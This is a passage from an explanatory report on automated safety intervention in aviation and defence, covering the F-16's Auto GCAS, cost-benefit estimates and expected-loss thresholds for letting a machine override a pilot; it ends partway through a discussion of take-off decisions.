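# Automated intervention in defence and aviation: weighing prevented losses against false activations

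## What automated intervention is and where it is used

In automated intervention, a machine takes or changes an action on its own to prevent a loss, rather than warning a person who then has to act. Aircraft and weapons have carried such systems for decades. In a well-documented case in Arizona on 5 May 2016, an F-16 fighter's computers pulled it out of a dive while its pilot was unconscious.

The pilot, a trainee from an allied country, was practising air combat against his instructor in a second F-16. He pulled into a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity), which drained the blood from his brain, and he passed out. He told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he never had the narrowing of vision that normally comes first. His aircraft fell into a dive in full afterburner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and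 colleagues, 2022) gives the sequence by altitude. At 12,500 feet the instructor radioed "two recover". Just above 11,000 feet a recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude", and the instructor repeated his order. At about 9,000 feet, as he shouted it a third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the aircraft to wings level and pulled up.

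According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), the head-up display video shows the recovery starting at around 8,700 feet and 650 knots, in a dive that had reached 55 degrees nose down. An aircraft at that speed and angle loses about 900 feet a second, so only about four seconds separated the instructor's first call from the automatic recovery. The trainee woke to the word "recover", saw the ground and pulled up. The aircraft was already rolling upright, and according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he added g to a recovery that the system had begun. The recovery ended less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

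Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a form of run time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches the aircraft and the commands of its human or automated pilot. The monitor passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with its own. In their notation, the pilot's desired input is *u*<sub>des</sub> and the input that reaches the aircraft is *u*<sub>act</sub>; an intervention is any moment when the two differ. The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit, because by then it may be too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore relies on forecasts, which are sometimes wrong.

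### Four outcomes, and a fifth complaint

Two facts settle what kind of outcome each occasion produces: whether the threat was real, and whether the machine acted.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine acts** | Correct action | False activation |
| **The machine does not act** | Missed detection | Correct inaction |

The Arizona recovery was a correct action. Nearly all other flying involves correct inaction, which nobody notices. The table records only whether the system acted, not whether the action worked. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied how to bring the technology to light aircraft for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their report, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, therefore separately counts "unresolved" collisions, in which the system activates but the aircraft still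 hits the ground. It also sets aside missed detections that the designers deliberately accepted, such as crashes that happen when lowering the landing gear has disabled the system.

In one of their examples of a false activation, ice blocks the pitot tube, the forward-facing probe used to measure an aircraft's airspeed. The computers read a speed far below the true one, infer that the wing is about to stall, and engage the autopilot to push the nose down. The wing was never near a stall, and if the aircraft is close to the ground, the protection itself puts it in danger.

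A nuisance activation is different. Picture a fighter pilot flying low through a canyon towards a ridge that she can see perfectly well. She intends to pull up in another second, and the system pulls up first. The ridge was real and so was the forecast; the intervention merely came before an aware operator would have acted, and it spoiled her run. In the table this belongs in the top left cell, which is why counts of "correct" activations can look good while pilots complain. Engineers took the problem seriously enough to devote the final flight of the Auto GCAS test programme in part to it. The aircraft flew at low level from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, as Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes, to see whether the system would produce "nuisance fly-ups".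 (A fly-up is the automatic recovery: the roll to wings level and a 5 g pull.)

Sources use these terms differently. Wright-Patterson's account describes nuisance fly-ups as "unwarranted" activations, which could cover both kinds of error. The U.S. rule on cockpit alerts in transport aircraft, quoted by the FAA (2022), requires designers to minimise the effects of "false and nuisance alerts". LeClair and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. A nuisance activation comes from a system that is working as designed, while an erroneous activation comes from an anomaly such as a mistake in the terrain database. They would rate a nuisance activation as a "minor" failure and an erroneous one as "major", rising to "hazardous" at night, in cloud or at low altitude, where a pilot has more trouble recognising the error and less room to correct it.

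The designers of Auto GCAS also ranked false activations as worse than missed detections. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists their three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because a false activation can kill a pilot who was in no danger, while a missed detection leaves a pilot in the danger he already faced. LeClair and colleagues accept this ranking as a principle of regulation too, and would tolerate a higher rate of failed rescues than of hazards caused by the system.

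A missed detection by Auto GCAS leaves a pilot no worse off than having no system only if the pilot flies the same way with it as without it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots who overtrust Auto GCAS may fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them. A missed detection can then leave them worse off, since they would not have taken the risk without the system.

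### From informing to acting

Researchers usually describe the division of work between person and machine as a scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed it into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. This report needs only five levels: informing, warning, recommending, acting unless vetoed, and acting alone.

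An F-16 with Auto GCAS combines four functions in one cockpit: information, warning, recommendation and automatic action. Two chevrons on the head-up display move together as a collision comes nearer, showing the pilot how close the system is to taking over. "Altitude, altitude" is a warning because it draws attention to a danger but leaves the response open. "Pull up" is a recommendation because it names the response. In the fly-up, the system acts alone. According to the altitudes Hobbs and colleagues give for the Arizona dive, the spoken "pull up" came at around 8,000 feet, after the automatic recovery had started.

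The missing step is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) treats levels 7 to 10 as autonomous operation by the machine. Those levels differ mainly in what the machine reports to the human afterwards.

The levels of the scale differ in how much the outcome depends on the person. Informing, warning and recommending all fail if nobody responds. With a veto, the system acts unless the person objects, so it can still protect an unconscious pilot, but the wait for an objection causes a delay. A realistic allowance for human reaction is five seconds, the time that collision avoidance logic on airliners assumes a pilot needs to respond to an instruction. In the Arizona dive, five seconds corresponded to about 4,500 feet of lost altitude.

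Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects that a single scale from human control to computer control treats more automation as less human control by definition. He proposes measuring the two separately. Auto GCAS supports his argument. It acts on its own, which places it near the top of any one-dimensional scale, yet the pilot can override a fly-up or switch the system off beforehand. A system's position on the scale shows who starts the action, but designers decide separately who can stop it.

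### Five families of systems

**Ground collision avoidance.** Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and takes control when a collision is imminent. More than 600 U.S. Air Force F-16s had it by 2016, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) dates its arrival on the F-35 to 2019. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes the F-16 version as under active expansion and upgrade. Civil aircraft mostly carry terrain warning systems, which leave the flying to the pilot.

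**Airborne collision avoidance.** The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) and its successor, ACAS X, help prevent collisions with other aircraft. U.S. rules require TCAS on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that both systems first issue a warning, called a traffic alert, and then, if necessary, a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The pilot normally flies the recommended manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin and the U.S. government have developed a military counterpart, Auto ACAS, which manoeuvres the fighter automatically.

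**Flight envelope protection** keeps an aircraft within the limits of speed, attitude and load beyond which it stalls, loses control or breaks. On some airliners it does this by limiting the pilot's commands to what is safe, and on some light aircraft by engaging the autopilot. It acts on its own, often so smoothly that the pilot barely notices. Its characteristic failure occurs when a pitot tube, used to measure airspeed, ices over.

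**Emergency autoland** is designed for light aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. Garmin's system starts when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding to prompts, then chooses an airport, flies there and lands. Of the aviation systems, it comes closest to acting unless vetoed, because a pilot who is well can answer the prompts or disconnect it. There is time for a veto because an aircraft in level flight has minutes to spare.

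**Automatic defensive weapons** shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or shells that arrive too fast for a crew to deliberate over each one. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun can search, track and fire by itself in its automatic mode, but in another mode a person has to authorise the shot, so its step on the scale depends on the mode selected. Unlike a false fly-up, a false activation can kill someone the weapon was not protecting.

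### How much of this is AI

Automated intervention involves very little AI, if AI means software that has learned its behaviour from data. Most fielded systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. LeClair and colleagues call Auto GCAS complex but deterministic, with behaviour that testers can fully understand and check against clear rules, although they add that finding every unsafe behaviour is still hard. Katz and colleagues describe TCAS as a large set of if-then statements applied to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. The designers of ACAS X instead specified a probabilistic model of encounters and a set of costs. A computer then worked out the best advisory for each situation by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from outcomes to actions. The resulting logic is fixed before take-off and does not learn in flight.

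Learned components are newer and less common, and the prominent examples are experiments. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the U.S. defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests, with a pilot aboard who could flip a switch to return to human control. The AI in those tests acts as the pilot, which is a different job from intervention. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports a test closer to intervention, in which AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares a project with the same aim to Auto GCAS, except that the aircraft avoids a missile instead of the ground. Engineers have also used a simple rule-based monitor to keep a learned controller within safe limits.

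### The question for whoever gives permission

Whoever approves one of these systems, whether rule-based or learned, must decide what losses, probabilities and available time would justify letting it act without asking a person. The losses from a false activation and from a missed detection are rarely equal. Together they determine the activation threshold, which is the probability of a real threat above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. The time available is the number of seconds left until an immediate recovery would only just clear the ground, or the equivalent for a missile or another aircraft. It determines whether the system can consult anyone before acting.

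Over Arizona, all of these considerations favoured automatic intervention. A needless pull-up at 8,700 feet would only have spoiled a training exercise, a crash was almost certain without intervention, and the only person who could override the system was unconscious. A ship's crew watching an unidentified aircraft approach may have just as few seconds to act, but the threat is much less certain, and if the weapon fires wrongly, the people in that aircraft die.

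## Showing that warnings are not enough and pricing the losses

Taking control from a pilot is drastic, so advocates of doing so first have to show that milder remedies have failed. For the F-16, these were warnings, experience and training. They had to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realising it. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 such F-16 accidents in the U.S. Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Mayer, in *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, counts 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost from the aircraft's entry into service in 1979 to about 2010. Both counts average between two and three aircraft a year.

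Air Force sources agree that CFIT accounts for about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, but they disagree about its share of the aircraft lost. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26 percent, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives roughly half. The lower figure may describe a wider fleet, since Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, give 25 percent for all Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years. Definitions also vary. The laboratory counts crashes in which the pilot has passed out, but Lippert, a military officer who argued for fitting automatic recovery to the Navy's F/A-18 fighters, says that these are not technically CFIT, though he includes two clear cases in his own totals. CFIT probably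 accounts for a larger share of deaths than of aircraft losses because pilots often have time to eject after an engine failure, but not when they haven't noticed the ground.

Griffin and colleagues report that neither total flying experience nor recent flying affected the CFIT rate, and that additional training did not prevent the accidents. They worked for Lockheed Martin and AFRL, which developed Auto GCAS, and they state the finding without the data, so a sceptic could fairly ask for more evidence. Individual cases do fit the finding. Air Force Magazine reports that Matthew LaCourse, a retired lieutenant colonel working as a contract pilot, died in November 2014 when he became disoriented during an intercept and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico.

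### The warning dilemma

Engineers had been adding warnings to the F-16 since it entered service. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the aircraft had received six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, with no change in its accident rate per flight hour.

A warning must leave the pilot time to react. According to Lippert, a pilot needs about a quarter of a second to recognise a cue, and low-altitude training allows three-quarters of a second in all before the aircraft starts to respond. In a typical dive-bombing run at 480 knots and 30 degrees nose down, the aircraft loses more than 300 feet in that time. A warning therefore has to sound at least 300 feet higher than the point where an automatic recovery would have to begin.

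That margin is enough only for an attentive pilot. A pilot absorbed in a target takes longer to react, so the designer has to add height to the margin to save him. But alert pilots deliberately fly within that added height to line up a shot or stay below a ridge, so they hear "pull up" on run after run when nothing is wrong. Griffin and colleagues describe a nuisance-prone system that pilots learn to ignore, and Burns said that some pilots switched the warnings off. Delaying the warning to prevent these false alarms makes it too late for the distracted pilot it was meant to save. An automatic recovery avoids this trade-off because it doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to react. It can wait until the pilot could no longer save himself, by which point an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

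Some pilots would not respond to a warning however early it came. Griffin and colleagues list pilots who are overloaded with tasks, fixated on one thing, spatially disoriented, or knocked unconscious by g-forces, as the trainee over Arizona was.

The F/A-18's record is more favourable to warnings. Lippert reports that after the Navy and Marine Corps fitted a terrain warning system, the fleet had no CFIT accidents for four years. The accidents then resumed, and over the system's first ten years the fleet lost 0.42 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, against 0.54 over the F/A-18's whole life. That is a drop of 22 percent, and the true drop was larger because the lifetime rate includes those ten years. The Super Hornet, the newer version of the aircraft, had lost only one aircraft to CFIT in more than 1.2 million hours, without automatic recovery. So Burns's observation that warnings made no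 difference holds for the F-16 but not for every fighter. The F/A-18 figures support the weaker claim that warnings prevent only some of these accidents. Five F/A-18s flew into the ground between 2014 and the time Lippert wrote, killing five aviators.

When there is more time, a warning may be enough. The Defense Science Board (1997), a committee of outside advisers to the U.S. Secretary of Defense, described a new civil warning system that gave a crew 60 seconds' notice of terrain ahead and 30 seconds' warning to pull up. The Air Force wanted such equipment for all its aircraft except fighters, for which it recommended systems that could take control if the pilot did not respond.

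### The missing denominator

Automatic recovery nevertheless took decades to reach the squadrons. AFRL began research in 1984. According to Shapiro, the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, when the programme stopped because of a study of accidents in which disoriented pilots had flown into terrain. Work resumed later in the decade as a joint project with Sweden, and in 1998 the team demonstrated the system on an F-16 from the operational fleet. Griffin and colleagues attribute the next delay to the prohibitive price of the new avionics and flight control hardware the aircraft would have needed. Flight International reported that pilots were also reluctant to hand control to a computer.

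The services' purchasing practices made this worse. The Defense Science Board found that budget procedures gave them little reason to invest in technology that would avoid losses years later. They favoured combat equipment and a low initial price for each aircraft. An aircraft without collision avoidance is cheaper to buy, but the cost of replacing it after a crash falls on a later budget. The board recommended including accidents in life-cycle cost and speeding up the development of automatic ground collision avoidance. Life-cycle cost is everything a service spends on an aircraft from purchase to retirement.

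In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, went to AFRL to review the programme. He told Shapiro that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". It listed accidents without the number of hours flown. Accident counts alone cannot show whether flying is becoming safer. If a fleet loses four aircraft in 400,000 hours and later loses two in 200,000, it has half as many accidents but the same accident rate. Forecasting losses also requires a rate, because the number of future accidents depends on how much the fleet will fly.

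Mapes checked the accident reports and obtained the flying hours from the Air Force's training division. Using rates instead of counts, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He presented the case at a joint safety summit in Florida less than a year later.

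Shapiro credits this review with winning the Air Force's approval, but other events also favored approval. In 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set a goal of halving the accident rate, and the Pentagon later raised the target to a 75 percent reduction. Griffin and colleagues explain that Auto GCAS no longer needed new hardware on newer F-16s because the Air Force had upgraded them for other reasons between 2000 and 2005. It is hard to say whether Mapes's improved estimate of the benefit or the lower cost after the upgrades mattered more. Even then, in a speech that Mayer reports, General Donald Hoffman, who led the command responsible for Air Force equipment, called the story a lesson in winning over "perhaps an unwilling customer".

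### The business case

Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would preserve $65 worth of airframes. Other estimates are far lower. A 2006 Defense Department study, which Lippert summarises, forecast a return of $7 per dollar for ground collision avoidance on the F/A-18, at a cost of $91.8 million. For the F-16 it forecast only $1.70 per dollar over 14 years, but that was for an integrated system that would also prevent mid-air collisions, at a forecast cost of about $500 million. By 2016 AFRL was reporting a return of $3 per dollar on the F-16's ground system. The four aircraft saved by then, at $45 million each, were worth $180 million, three times the $60 million cost of development and fitting.

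Most of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate covers, but the $65 estimate is an outlier. At a cost of $60 million, a return of 65 to 1 would mean saving $3.9 billion, or about 87 F-16s at $45 million each. That is as many F-16s as CFIT destroyed in the type's first three decades. Mapes must have assumed a larger set of aircraft, a much lower cost or both, but Shapiro does not give Mapes's inputs. Without them, the figure is more useful as evidence of how the system was promoted than as an estimate of its value.

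Fabara forecasts more modest savings for about 640 newer F-16s, at 14 aircraft, 10 lives and $530 million over the rest of their service. The modification was harder to justify financially for older F-16s, because their analogue flight control computers had no software to modify and engineers had to add digital processor cards. Griffin and colleagues estimated that, if each aircraft flew 300 hours a year, the modification would pay for itself in 2.5 to 5.5 years, depending on how many of the about 400 aircraft in the U.S. Air Force and 1,000 abroad received it.

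All these estimates rest on the same basic calculation:

net saving = *H* × *r* × *e* × *C* − *F*

*H* is the number of hours the fleet will fly with the system, *r* the accident rate per hour without it, *e* the fraction of those accidents it prevents, *C* the cost of one loss, and *F* the cost of developing and fitting it.

Published figures supply most of the inputs for the newer F-16s. Fabara's 640 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year for the 14 years of the 2006 study, give 2.69 million hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of CFIT deaths, and this example assumes the same percentage for aircraft losses. Each loss costs $45 million, and fitting the system costs $60 million. The accident rate is harder to find because Fabara reports 34 accidents without flying hours, the defect Mapes complained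 about. The F/A-18's lifetime rate of 0.54 per 100,000 hours can be used instead.

At that rate the fleet would lose 14.5 aircraft, and the system would save 14.2 of them. The saved aircraft would be worth $640 million, or $580 million after subtracting the cost of fitting the system. The result is close to Fabara's forecast of 14 aircraft. Some of that agreement is luck, since the rate comes from a different fighter, but it suggests that the official forecast was based on similar assumptions.

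Because the first four inputs multiply together, a 10 percent error in any of them changes the gross saving by 10 percent. Some inputs could be further off than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to one input | Net saving |
|---|---|
| None | $580 million |
| Accident rate of the older F/A-18s (1 loss per 160,000 hours) | $681 million |
| Accident rate of the Super Hornet (1 loss per 1.2 million hours) | $39 million |
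| 7 years of service instead of 14 | $260 million |
| 80 percent of accidents prevented instead of 98 | $463 million |
| Aircraft worth $38 million each, as Fabara's totals imply | $481 million |
| Double the cost of fitting | $520 million |

The accident rate affects the result most. The rates for two versions of the same naval fighter differ more than sevenfold, enough to turn an excellent investment into a marginal one. The Super Hornet's rate is based on a single crash, so one more would have doubled it. Remaining service life has the next largest effect, which is why fitting the system to old aircraft is harder to justify. Effectiveness matters less, despite the attention it gets. FlightGlobal reported in the 1990s, when American and Swedish engineers were testing an earlier version, that the system could eliminate 95 percent of military CFIT accidents. Raising that figure to 98 percent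 adds only about $20 million in this calculation.

The break-even rate is about one loss in two million hours. That is a low threshold for a fighter, provided the system is mostly software. Preventing mid-air collisions is harder to justify because it requires a data link between aircraft. Lippert calculated a return of only $1.10 per dollar for an integrated system on the F/A-18, assuming a cost of $500 million, 80 percent effectiveness and seven years of service.

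### What a prevented death is worth

Most of these calculations include only aircraft. Lippert notes that the Naval Safety Center had valued trained aircrew at $1.1 million each since the 1980s, and argues that the true cost can reach $9 million or more. Both figures measure a trained aviator's value as an asset to the service.

Civil regulators start instead from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department updates, gives $14.2 million as the current American value for analyses with a 2025 base year. The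 value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. The department sends the yearly value to its agencies, including the FAA, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* requires an economic analysis for every proposed and final rule.

Applying the civil value of a life to the F-16 changes the estimate little. Ten lives come to $91 million at the 2012 value, about a sixth of the $530 million that Fabara expected the Air Force to save, and $142 million at today's value. The aircraft makes up most of the loss because a fighter usually carries one person and costs tens of millions of dollars. In a light aircraft carrying four people, the deaths would count for $56.8 million, far more than the aircraft is worth. A regulator who priced only the aircraft would therefore reject equipment that was well worth having.

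The civil method also makes the value of a life explicit, so anyone can challenge it. The Defense Science Board noted that the FAA and the airlines routinely used cost-benefit analysis when choosing safety equipment, and urged the military services to do the same.

### The cost these sums leave out

None of the published business cases described here includes a cost for false activations. The Defense Science Board, for example, started from accident costs of $1.2 billion a year across the services and assumed $1.75 billion of safety spending over ten years, on everything from flight recorders to research. It also assumed that accidents would fall by about 10 percent a year from the fourth year. On those assumptions, the programme broke even in its sixth year and was $1.5 billion ahead by its tenth. The Board's model counts only accidents and the price of the equipment as costs, so it leaves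 out any harm the equipment itself might cause.

For flight recorders that is reasonable. A system that can pull 5 g without asking needs another term:

net saving = *H* × *r* × *e* × *C* − *F* − *H* × *f* × *D*

Here *f* is the number of false activations per flight hour and *D* is the average cost of one. In the worked example, the $580 million saving over 2.69 million flight hours comes to $216 an hour, so the system is worth having if false activations cost less than that. If one in 1,000 false activations destroyed a $45 million aircraft, their average cost would be $45,000. One about every 210 hours, which is more than one a year for each aircraft, would then cancel the whole saving. At the Super Hornet's lower accident rate there are fewer losses to prevent, so one every 3,100 hours would cancel it.

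Nuisance activations cost money even if they never hurt anyone, because pilots who find a system annoying turn it off. If they did so for a fifth of their flying hours, effectiveness would fall from 98 to 78 percent and the saving would shrink by about $128 million. The old warnings failed partly for this reason, and an automatic system could too.

Auto GCAS's designers dealt with this by ranking their requirements, and they gave up protection as a result. Several F-16 operators asked for the system to work during landing as well, but a study found that landing coverage would be hard to integrate and likely to cause nuisance recoveries, so Griffin and colleagues proposed automated landing aids instead.

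A strict design rule can justify leaving false activations out of the calculation, but only if the finished system meets it. Until *f* and *D* have been estimated from tests and service records, leaving them out of a business case means assuming that both are negligible. A fleet average also can't be used to decide when the system should intervene, because that depends on how likely a crash is at that moment and what a mistaken recovery would cost in that situation.

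## Working out when the machine should act instead of the human

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing the expected loss from relying on a human to respond to a possible failure with that from relying on a machine, and choosing whichever is lower. Each expected loss is the sum of the losses from every possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability.

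### Two expected costs

The method resembles signal detection theory, the standard account of how an observer tells a real signal from noise. It needs two error rates for the human and the same two for the machine. The miss rate *m* is the fraction of real threats that get no response, and the false alarm rate *f* is the fraction of harmless occasions that get one. The remaining inputs don't depend on who has the job: the base rate *b*, the cost of a miss *C*<sub>miss</sub> and the cost of a false alarm *C*<sub>false</sub>. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs per occasion are:

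human: *b* × *m*<sub>H</sub> × *C*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *f*<sub>H</sub> × *C*<sub>false</sub>

machine: *b* × *m*<sub>M</sub> × *C*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *f*<sub>M</sub> × *C*<sub>false</sub>

Suppose a real threat occurs in one check per million. A pilot misses one threat in ten and never pulls up needlessly, while a machine misses one in a hundred and pulls up needlessly once per 100,000 checks. Count a crash as 1,000 units of harm and a needless pull-up as 1. Over a million checks, the pilot's misses cause an average of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units of harm. The machine's misses cause 10 units and its ten needless pull-ups cause another 10, for a total of 20, a fifth of the pilot's. If each needless pull-up counted as 9 units, the two totals would be equal at 100. Above 9 units, the decision should stay with the pilot.

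Whether a machine should lean towards false alarms or misses depends on how much harm each does relative to the other. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with elevator doors. A door that fails to detect a person can injure them, whereas a false alarm at worst sends people to the stairs, so the designer should accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. Unnecessary fly-ups interrupt a fighter's mission, so Auto GCAS has to keep them very rare.

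### The activation threshold

These totals show who should have the job over the long run, but they leave out the evidence on a particular occasion, when the sensors may show a faint or overwhelming sign of danger. To use that evidence, let *p* be the probability that the threat is real this time. Let *L* be the loss if the threat is real and nobody averts it, and *k* the loss from intervening when there is no threat. Let *r* be the chance that the machine's action succeeds against a real threat (in the business case, *r* stood for the accident rate), and *h* the chance that the human recovers unaided.

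Leaving the situation to the human costs something only if the threat is real and the human fails:

cost of leaving it = *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Acting costs something if the threat is real and the machine fails, or if there was no threat:

cost of acting = *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*k*

Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*k* < *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*k* < *pL*(*r* − *h*). Adding *pk* to both sides gives *k* < *p*[*k* + *L*(*r* − *h*)], and dividing by the bracket gives the activation threshold:

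*p\** = *k* / (*k* + *L*(*r* − *h*))

The machine should act when *p*, the probability that the threat is real, is above the threshold *p\**. This rule holds only if *r*, the machine's chance of recovering, is greater than *h*, the human's. Otherwise, acting brings no benefit against a real threat and causes a loss of *k* when there is no threat, so the machine should never act, however strong the evidence.

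If *L* = 1,000, *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.98, the threshold depends on the human. This value of *r* matches the share of CFIT deaths that AFRL expects Auto GCAS to prevent.

| Chance that the human recovers unaided (*h*) | Activation threshold (*p\**) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.21% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 3.2% |
| 0.97 | 9.1% |
| 0.98 or more | never act |

The machine should take over when the probability of a crash passes 1.2 percent if the pilot would recover nine times in ten, or 0.11 percent if the pilot would recover one time in ten. Both thresholds are far below 50 percent because the loss from a crash is a thousand times the loss from a needless pull-up.

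The formula leaves out nuisance activations. Applying *k* to them as well raises the threshold at *h* = 0.9 only from 1.23 to 1.25 percent. The correction matters more when pilots recover nearly as often as the machine does, because intervening then prevents few additional losses.

*h* depends on how much time the pilot has left, so a designer can't treat it as a fixed property of the pilot. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE review of research on failure detection, describes how Curry and Gai divided any response into detecting the failure, identifying it and correcting it. The pilot must succeed at all three. If the stages are independent, a pilot with a 97 percent chance at each recovers about 91 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent chance recovers only about half the time. Running short of time lowers the chance of success at every stage, so *h* falls from second to second as the ground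 approaches.

The machine has a reason to wait. Early on, an alert pilot will probably recover, so the threshold for acting is high, and the forecast is still uncertain. A few seconds later, the threshold is lower and the forecast is better. But once the time available runs out, *r*, the machine's chance of success, also collapses because no pull-up will clear the ground. The best moment to act is therefore late, just before *r* starts to fall.

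Some interventions do so little harm when activated wrongly that almost any evidence justifies them. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a terrain warning and tried to climb at full thrust, but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the accident. He finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time. If he is right, *k* is close to zero for that action, and so is the threshold.

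### Why most alarms can be false

The threshold is a probability that the threat is real, given the alarm. Engineers usually quote something else, the probability of an alarm given a real threat. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(threat | alarm) = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *d* is the detection rate, the fraction of real threats that set off the alarm. For the machine in the first example, *b* = 1 in 1,000,000, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 1 in 100,000. In a billion checks there are 1,000 real threats, and the machine detects 990 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only 990 of roughly 10,990 alarms, or 9 percent, are real. Most alarms are false even though the machine catches 99 percent of threats and hardly ever errs on a harmless check, because harmless checks greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

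Nine percent is enough to act on in both worked cases. It is about seven times the threshold for the pilot who usually recovers and about eighty times the threshold for the pilot who usually doesn't. It would fall just short of the threshold for a pilot who recovers 97 percent of the time.

A machine can therefore be right to intervene even when most of its interventions are needless, provided the needless ones do little harm. With *h* = 0.9, an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being correct no longer justifies intervention once a false activation does more than about 8 units of harm. If losing a $45 million fighter is 1,000 units, that is about $360,000. With *h* = 0.1, the limit is about 87 units. If a false activation does as much harm as the loss it was meant to prevent, the alarm's chance of being correct must reach 93 percent with *h* = 0.9 or 53 percent with *h* = 0.1, both far above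 9 percent. Missile defence can face both a rare threat and false activations that kill.

The result also depends on what counts as a check. If a system checked once a second, and pilots recovered on their own from nine real threats in ten, the F/A-18's lifetime CFIT rate would imply one real threat in about 67 million checks. With the same detector, an alarm would have a 0.15 percent chance of being real, below the 1.2 percent threshold. The designers would have to cut false alarms to about one per 230 flight hours before it made sense to act on an alarm. That is close to the limit in the F-16's business case, which also put the cost of a false activation at a thousandth of an aircraft.

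Treating every second as a separate check is a simplification. A real dive lasts several seconds, so the system gets several chances to detect it. False alarms also come in clusters, because an error in a terrain map can set off the alarm each time an aircraft passes the same hill. A rate per flight hour, or per approach to terrain, is easier to compare with service records than a rate per check.

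Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 that people commonly neglect automation because of false alarms, and that designers often cause this by ignoring the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses. A laboratory test in which half the trials contain a threat hides the problem, because the detector in the example would be right 99.999 percent of the time when it sounded.

### Passing authority to the machine

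Inagaki applied expected loss to the decision airline pilots face when an engine fails during the take-off run. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop or take off, and, if stopping, begin to close the throttles. The rule depends on a speed called V1, which is calculated for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1 the crew should stop; at or above it they should take off and then make an emergency landing.

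In Inagaki's model, the sensor can raise a false alert. The pilot can hesitate over whether to believe an alert, or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. He then compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot is in charge with the expected loss if the computer is.

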